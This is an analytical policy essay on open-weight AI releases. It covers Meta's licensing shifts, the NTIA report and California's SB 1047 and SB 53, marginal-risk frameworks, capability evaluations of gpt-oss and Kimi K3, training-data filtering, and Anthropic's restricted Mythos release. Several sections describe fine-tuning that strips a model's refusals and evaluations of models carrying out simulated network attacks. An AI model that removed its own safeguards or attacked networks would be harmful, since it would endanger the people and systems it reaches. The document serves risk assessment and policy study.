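Meta sells advertising and uses AI models to build its own products. It could have kept Llama private and still had most of the same benefits, so releasing it has to bring some further benefit. In February 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that popular open software tends to become an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to build outsiders' improvements into its products, and that researchers like to work for companies that publish. Free models also reduce what OpenAI and Google can charge, leaving them less money to compete with. These benefits are hard to measure, and if Jamison and Yu are right that openness loses money in the short term, a company has to be patient to get them.

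### What the Llama licence allowed

Anyone could use Llama for free, including in commercial products, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission from Meta. That affected only a handful of companies, mostly Meta's largest rivals. Products had to display the words "Built with Llama", and Meta prohibited many uses, including military ones, though it made an exception for American national security agencies in November 2024. Meta also barred people from using Llama's outputs to improve competing language models, but relaxed that rule with Llama 3.1. It later withheld the rights to Llama 4 from companies based in the European Union.

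Meta also made some money from selling access to its models, though vastly less than it made from advertising. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that, according to a court filing, Meta took a share of the revenue that some companies earned by hosting Llama.

The license limits are consistent with Meta wanting Llama to become a standard. Small developers could use and spread it freely, but the few companies large enough to use it to compete with Meta had to ask Meta for permission first.

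### Can openness entrench large firms?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against this kind of openness in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in November 2024. They accept that open models can be more transparent and that people can reuse and extend them, but they dispute the claim that such models spread power. A developer with full access to a model still needs computing power, data, skilled labor and programming tools, and a few companies control most of the computing power and much of the rest.

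Widder and colleagues also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit that many AI researchers use. When outsiders build on it, their work fits easily into Meta's systems, and students who learn it are partly trained for jobs at Meta. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer made a similar point about LLaMA, writing that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Widder and colleagues add that companies use the good reputation of open source when they lobby against regulation.

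The usual reply is that users still gain control and choice. A hospital that runs Llama on its own machines can ignore Meta's later policy changes and move to another open model without asking anyone. These are advantages over renting access from a closed developer, whatever Meta's motives are.

Later events support the reply for the models themselves. If Meta hoped to lock developers into Llama, it failed, because many switched to Chinese models once those were better. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one if Meta and the American start-up Reflection had not just announced new models. But the criticism is stronger for the infrastructure. When Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model that month, three of the four places where people could download it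 belonged to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta showed that the model could run on two Apple desktop computers, though they needed about a terabyte of memory between them.

So a user can become less dependent on model sellers while remaining just as dependent on chipmakers and cloud companies. In the invented example, the model seller loses 40 when the model is free, and all of it may go to the chipmaker. Keeping models closed wouldn't solve this either, and Widder and colleagues don't propose it. They argue that openness can't replace other measures against concentrated power, such as antitrust enforcement.

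### The retreat

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta had published test scores from special versions that the public could not get, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg responded by setting up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg published another letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) saw a clear change of tone and took it as a sign that Meta might publish less. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) thought the sentence about open source concerned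 business as well as safety.

Zuckerberg gave the business reason on a call with investors that day. He said that Meta's views hadn't changed much and that it had never released everything. But he said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. A year earlier, he had dismissed the worry that releasing models would give away a technical advantage.

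Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, in April 2026 with closed weights and offered it mainly inside its own products. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Safety doesn't seem a strong explanation for keeping this model closed. It did well on some health tests, but *Life After Llama* notes that it was behind in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks by itself. Both abilities matter a good deal for cyberattacks. A company can reasonably want time to test a new design before an irreversible release, but the commercial reason is at least as plausible, because Meta was about to start selling access.

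It did so in July, offering Muse Spark 1.1 through an API. Quartz describes this as the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models. The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. A low price can achieve much of what a free release does. In the invented example, cutting the model's price from 40 to 10 lets the chipmaker charge 90, while the developer still gets paid and can cut off customers. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can also subsidise the price with its advertising revenue.

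Meta's advertising revenue can subsidise its models only up to a point. PPC Land reports that Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 but spent $31.08 billion on data centres and other capital investment, and ended the quarter with free cash flow of only $784 million. This gives Meta more reason to seek revenue from its models.

### A partial return

Meta resumed publishing weights on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer. Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on users. The programmer Simon Willison called it a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

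Two months later, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable American open-weight model to date. It was based on Muse Spark 1.2. By then Meta had released version 1.3 and a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder.

| Date | Model | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, until the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Almost anyone, with limits on the largest companies |
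| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | The same |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | The same, except companies based in the EU |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Almost anyone, with limits on companies that sell access |

The terms for Muse Spark Open reflect Meta's new business. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. This requirement applies to companies that might compete with Meta's own API, including many far smaller than Google, whereas the Llama licence singled out companies with very large numbers of users.

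Meta explained the return in several ways. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's letter of August 10, says the company would resume releasing "some open source models" now that its new division was up and running, which suggests the gap was a side effect of reorganisation. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training for the open version and says the model met the company's thresholds for release, though Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. An analyst at Constellation Research thought Meta had noticed that businesses were unhappy about the rising cost of running AI and wanted more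 control over their models.

Competition had also changed, because by October developers could already download Chinese models that were better at coding than Muse Spark Open. Riley reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85 on one coding test, while Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Like OpenAI in 2025, Meta therefore had less reason to keep its weights private.

In the August letter, Zuckerberg also made a new argument about safety. He wrote that superintelligent lawyers would make the courts less fair if only one person had one, but fairer if everyone did. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and said the most dangerous scenario was one in which leading laboratories trained powerful models and kept them for themselves. This argument resembles Altman's hope in 2015 that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, and Alexander's reply about Dr. Amoral applies to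 it too.

Even if the argument is right, it supports wide access to AI, not open weights specifically. A cheap service that anyone could use would give everyone a lawyer. PPC Land also observes that Zuckerberg skips the case in between, where everyone has access but some have much more than others. Meta's policy leads to a mild version of this, since the models people can download are weaker than those Meta keeps on its servers.

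### How long strategic openness lasts

Two of Zuckerberg's reasons from 2024 had weakened by the second half of 2026. Meta now sold access to its models, so giving one away could cost it revenue. He had also changed his mind about short leads. In 2024 he argued that publishing gave away little because competitors were so close. In the August 2026 letter he still considered them close, but concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta still wanted to avoid depending on a competitor, but it could do that with a closed model of its own.

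Under Lerner and Tirole's condition, Meta should publish the models it loses least by giving away, which would be small ones and those it has already improved on, and it roughly did so. If this pattern continues, outsiders can expect Meta's open models to be a version or two behind its best, under terms that may change with each release. That could change if Meta fell far behind again and had less to protect, or if advertising alone could comfortably pay for its research.

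After Meta's retreat, developers who had built on Llama kept the models they had downloaded but could no longer expect a successor. Sixteen months separated Llama 4 from Muse Glimmer, and a model that nobody improves loses value quickly in this field. Developers could move to Chinese models, but only because other companies had their own reasons to publish.

A company could make its openness more dependable by promising in a contract to publish each model's weights a fixed time after launch, unless independent reviewers found the model too dangerous. Meta has made no such promise. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. The August letter lets Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against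 them. They can object to a release that fails the criteria, but the arrangement does not oblige Meta to open a model that passes.

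## The 2024 US debate on regulating open weights, and the risks measured since

When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, no American law required it to show that the weights were safe to release. A week later, the US Department of Commerce advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. In August, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have put legal duties on developers of the largest models, open or closed. There was little evidence then about how much open weights added to existing dangers, and much of the debate was about what to do without that evidence.

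### The Commerce Department's advice

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments and received 332. NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence wasn't sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers restricting open weights, monitoring them, or simply promoting them. The agency chose monitoring. It wanted the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for action, and keep the power to restrict some classes of model later.

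NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater from large general-purpose models than from smaller models or other technology, such as search engines. And future open models had to add to the risk from the open models people could already download. The agency included the last condition because a restriction can't recall weights that are already public.

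The agency admitted that few risks could be shown to meet all three conditions, because researchers mostly study models after their release. Evidence that justified a restriction might therefore arrive only after the dangerous weights were public. This is a serious weakness in a plan to wait for evidence, because the release cannot be undone. NTIA's partial answer was to monitor the best closed models, since it expected open models to match them within months or years.

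### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027.

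These thresholds were high enough that the bill wouldn't have covered the largest Llama 3.1 model, the most capable open-weight model at the time. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, publish a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing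 power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

A developer had to consider how other people might modify the model, including by removing its safeguards, and take reasonable care that neither the original nor the altered copies enabled a critical harm. Anyone whose fine-tuning passed the thresholds became the developer of a new covered model, with duties of their own. Read literally, the definition of an altered copy included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out almost all the altered models on Hugging Face. That was probably a drafting mistake, since the rules on testing for modifications had no minimum cost.

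The shutdown rule was narrower, applying only to training and to copies that the developer controlled. A company that published its weights would have had no duty to switch off copies on other people's machines. The bill came closest to reaching those copies in a rule that would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers using enough computing power to train a covered model.

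### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable care"

The California Legislature weakened the standard of proof several times. An early draft would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications. A later draft asked for "reasonable assurance" instead, and exempted developers who could provide it from some of the duties. According to an analysis for the State Assembly, a committee proposed removing that exemption. The final text required every developer of a covered model to test it and take reasonable care.

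A developer that didn't know whether its model was dangerous would have failed the test under the early wording. The final wording allowed a developer to release a model despite some uncertainty if the developer had been careful and the remaining risk was reasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* quotes his demand that regulation be "based on empirical evidence".

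The complaint about small models was fair. NTIA had noticed the same problem with its own cut-off of 10 billion parameters, since some specialised tools for designing biological molecules fell below it. But SB 1047 used size only to decide which developers had duties, and whether they could release a covered model depended on the risk found in testing. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, responded by calling the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

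Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, also written by Wiener. It took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who report dangers. It omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown rule and compulsory audits. It still selects developers by computing power, an approach Newsom had criticised in 2024.

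### How to measure marginal risk

The most influential attempt to make the argument about evidence more rigorous came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of them worked at universities, and some at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. They set out six steps for judging any proposed misuse, based on the computer security practice of stating exactly who might attack what. One of their examples is a tool that automatically finds software flaws, which an attacker could exploit or a defender could repair.

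| Step | Question | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious, because an attacker needs only one flaw and automated search tools have existed for years |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
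| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of successful malicious use, and closed services also struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defences adapt? | Yes, because defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That defenders keep getting the best tools and use them, and that better models don't upset the balance |

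They concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case. The same method led to a different conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent, so it doesn't automatically favor openness. Open image models had already caused demonstrable harm there and ran on ordinary laptops, and plausible defences were hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their method to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Some studies had shown that a model could produce dangerous information but hadn't checked whether a web search would produce it too. The finding doesn't show that the risks were small, since a study can omit a step and still reach the right conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't determine by itself whether a model should be released, and that it can't detect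 kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### Who has to prove what

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published a few months earlier, was more cautious. Seger and others argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to open, at least at first. They wanted developers to assess what modified versions of a model could do before releasing it, and governments to enforce this when the stakes were high. They also wanted developers to look, where possible, for safer ways to provide the benefits of openness, such as supervised access for researchers.

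The two papers disagree less about facts than their conclusions suggest. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues accept that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, and that opening software and AI had so far been mostly beneficial. Kapoor and colleagues accept that better models could change their assessment. But Seger and colleagues want the developer to assess the danger first, while Kapoor and colleagues want governments to consider intervening once research has shown a significant marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that open developers can hardly meet rules that make them responsible for how others use a model. Without good evidence, a model would usually be released under their approach and delayed under Seger and colleagues'.

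A 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly quoted a warning that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The release of open weights cannot be undone, which favors caution if the possible harm is catastrophic. But no developer can prove that a model has no dangerous use, so a standard that required such proof would forbid every release.

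The duty to produce evidence can be separated from the burden of justifying a ban. Only the developer has the weights before release, so only the developer can test them fully or let someone else do so. That is a good reason to require developers to test, even if one thinks the state should have to justify any restriction. The final version of SB 1047 came close to this arrangement. Its supporters could still disagree about how much risk was "reasonable", which is partly a question of values.

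### Small steps toward a dangerous model

The baseline for comparison matters as much as the burden of proof. In a hypothetical test of how much a model helps an attacker, 100 points marks serious danger and the best open model scores 60. If a rule allows any release that scores at most three points above the best open model already available, developers could publish 14 models in turn, each scoring three points more than the last, and the final one would score 102. This "boiling frog" effect gets worse if the test is too imprecise to detect a three-point difference.

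NTIA's third condition has this problem, because it compares each new model with those already released. The agency recognized the danger and said that one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to distribute another. SB 1047 set a different baseline. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but didn't count other covered models as a source. A company therefore couldn't have justified a dangerous release by pointing to an equally large model that a competitor had published. But it might have had to withhold capabilities that attackers already had, which would have deprived its users of them and protected few people.

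A developer can avoid the problem by using two tests, one for the risk that a release adds and one for the total risk. OpenAI's researchers recommended this in 2025, after trying to measure both for gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most developers had tested the safety of open models by checking how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after altering the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore made private versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

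OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that threshold. In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

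The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the altered model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model hadn't reached "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

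This was a better test than a count of refusals, but it left room for doubt. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and a fairly small set of training material, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They didn't alter the rival open models in the same way, which probably understated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. The choice of o3 was also convenient, because OpenAI was by then treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology as a precaution. OpenAI also designed the test itself and had an interest in the result, since it wanted to release the model.

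The researchers warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without a clear jump in any one of them, and that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at the same pace.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a much stronger model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, and with the best American closed models.

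In one test, models had to turn each of 41 recent, known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

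The evaluators inferred that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network, alarms had no consequences, and the designers had left a route through it. The evaluators called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

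Kimi K3's marginal risk looks modest by the usual comparisons, because it was somewhat better than an existing open model and far worse than the best closed ones. But about a year earlier, gpt-oss had failed every simulated network attack it tried without hints. Although the simulations were different and the scores aren't directly comparable, open models had plainly improved a great deal through steps that each looked moderate.

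The comparison with closed models also needs care, because the evaluators switched off those models' safeguards to measure what they could do, whereas ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot later released the weights, so others could run the model on their own machines (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The UK institute, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) on the gap between open and closed models, warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare before today's best attacking abilities might be available without the same safeguards.

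### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also try to make a model safer to publish by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Safeguards added after the main training have mostly failed against attackers who can alter the weights, often within a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether omitting the material would withstand such attacks for longer.

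The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. A search for suspicious terms cleared more than 90% of the documents. In the strictest version, the team discarded the rest. In another, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of the training data and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

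The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on the dangerous topics, and no better than chance on the harder form of the test. They also withstood 10,000 steps of training, on about 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

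However, that attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which might cost $100 to rent, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least 10,000 times as much to spend. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when the researchers gave them a relevant document. A second kind of safeguard helped with this problem, but no combination of the safeguards withstood every attack the team tried. The test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon.

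OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biological knowledge and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had seen the full datasets, and found no clear difference in biology. Perhaps a model can learn nearly as much from half the material, in which case only thorough removal would work.

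Thorough removal also has a drawback, because knowledge that helps an attacker may also help a vaccine researcher. Anthropic reported from its own filtering experiments that a developer can trade usefulness against safety by changing how strictly it filters. The company said it was an open question how well filtering can separate harmful from beneficial uses when both depend on the same knowledge.

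A newer method is meant to avoid that choice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a way to add removable compartments to a model. When the model is trained on material in a sensitive category, such as virology or cybersecurity, only that category's compartment changes. The developer can later delete the compartment, which leaves a model close to one that was never trained on the material. *Anthropic Develops GRAM* (2026) reports that the team used four categories, so a single training run could produce 2⁴ = 16 versions with different combinations of knowledge. A developer could in principle publish the version with every compartment deleted and offer the others to approved users.

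Nobody has shown that this works at full scale. The largest model in the experiments had five billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it hasn't used the method in any products and may never do so. A published version would probably share the main weakness of filtered models, because an attacker could supply the missing information in a document.

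Filtering training data also seems more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Facts about dangerous viruses are hard to work out from general biology alone, but breaking into a computer draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no company selling a coding model will remove from the training data.

### Is the evidence still insufficient?

For cyberattacks, NTIA's 2024 finding is out of date. When Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, they assumed that better models wouldn't change the balance between attackers and defenders. An open-weight model has now completed a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, though only once in ten attempts. Someone applying the six steps today would have to check that assumption again.

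The evidence on biology is weaker. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological and similar weapons than the internet did. By mid-2025, some closed developers were no longer confident of that. But the gpt-oss study found that an open model added only a little. That study is now well over a year old, and it measured answers to questions rather than whether people get further in a laboratory with the model's help than without it.

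Whether to restrict open weights also depends on how many more attacks would succeed because of a release, how easily the same attackers could misuse a closed model instead, and what defenders and other users would lose from a restriction. Tests on simulated networks don't measure any of these. The results for Kimi K3 probably justify requiring tests before the release of a similarly capable model, but they are weaker support for a ban.

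NTIA feared that the evidence might come only after the weights were public. For Kimi K3 it came slightly earlier, because Moonshot offered the model as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American evaluators published their assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline, but neither body had the authority to stop the Beijing company from releasing the weights.

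## Claude Mythos Preview and release to selected users

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can let some people use the model and refuse others. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to organisations that write or maintain important software, so that they could repair the worst flaws before attackers had an equally good model.

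### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to the model. They were to use it for defensive work on their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

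Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and feared that some would be less careful. It didn't plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once its safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs.

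Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, when the company invited about 150 more organisations. The new organisations included power, water and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

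Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on June 9, two months after the first partners got access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, whose filters blocked requests for help with hacking and many harmless requests that resembled them. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, as still limited to a small set of vetted organisations. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply.

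### How large was the jump?

A company may benefit from calling its product too powerful to sell. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, much as researchers had accused OpenAI over GPT-2. On June 11, 2026, the independent research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working method of attacking through that flaw.

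Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks.

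The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

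The clearest improvement was in writing exploits, which supports the restriction more than it might seem to. Attackers need that skill most because they can't do without an exploit, though defenders can also use one to confirm that a flaw is real.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives the best-known argument for this kind of head start in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Toner thinks this would fail because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could guard the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large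 enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

She recommends treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society can prepare. Operators of power grids could improve their security, software companies could build the best models into defensive tools, and governments could plan for recovery from large attacks. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting people start preparing before a dangerous model exists.

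If repairs take four months and attackers get an equivalent model six months after the defenders do, the defenders finish two months before the attackers get it. If the lag is three months, the defenders are exposed for one month. The result also depends on when each defender starts. In the table, whose dates are all invented, the developer gives its partners a model on January 1 and sells it to everyone else on March 1.

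| | Repairs finished | Open weights on July 1 (six-month lag) | Open weights on April 1 (three-month lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | May 1 | Two months to spare | Exposed for one month |
| Everyone else | July 1 | Finished just in time | Exposed for three months |

The partners' head start helps an organisation outside the programme only if it uses software that a partner has repaired. In practice, outsiders also got a version whose filters blocked much of the security work they might have wanted to do.

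The four months have to include the time users take to install a fix, because publishing it also reveals to attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that an open-weight model could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build attacks before the updates reached users. Finding flaws faster doesn't shorten this delay, so software companies also have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

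In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come too close to Mythos for restriction to matter. That would be a good objection to a permanent ban, but a few months' restriction can still be worth having if defenders use the time. Toner accepts that defenders might not have enough time, because overhauling the security of critical infrastructure could prove too hard, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

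### Measuring the lag

Estimates from the second half of 2026 put open models about two to seven months behind closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open models with earlier closed models that performed about as well and compared their release dates. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index that combines tests of many abilities and looked, for each open model, for the first closed model on public sale that had scored as high.

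| Estimate | Abilities tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
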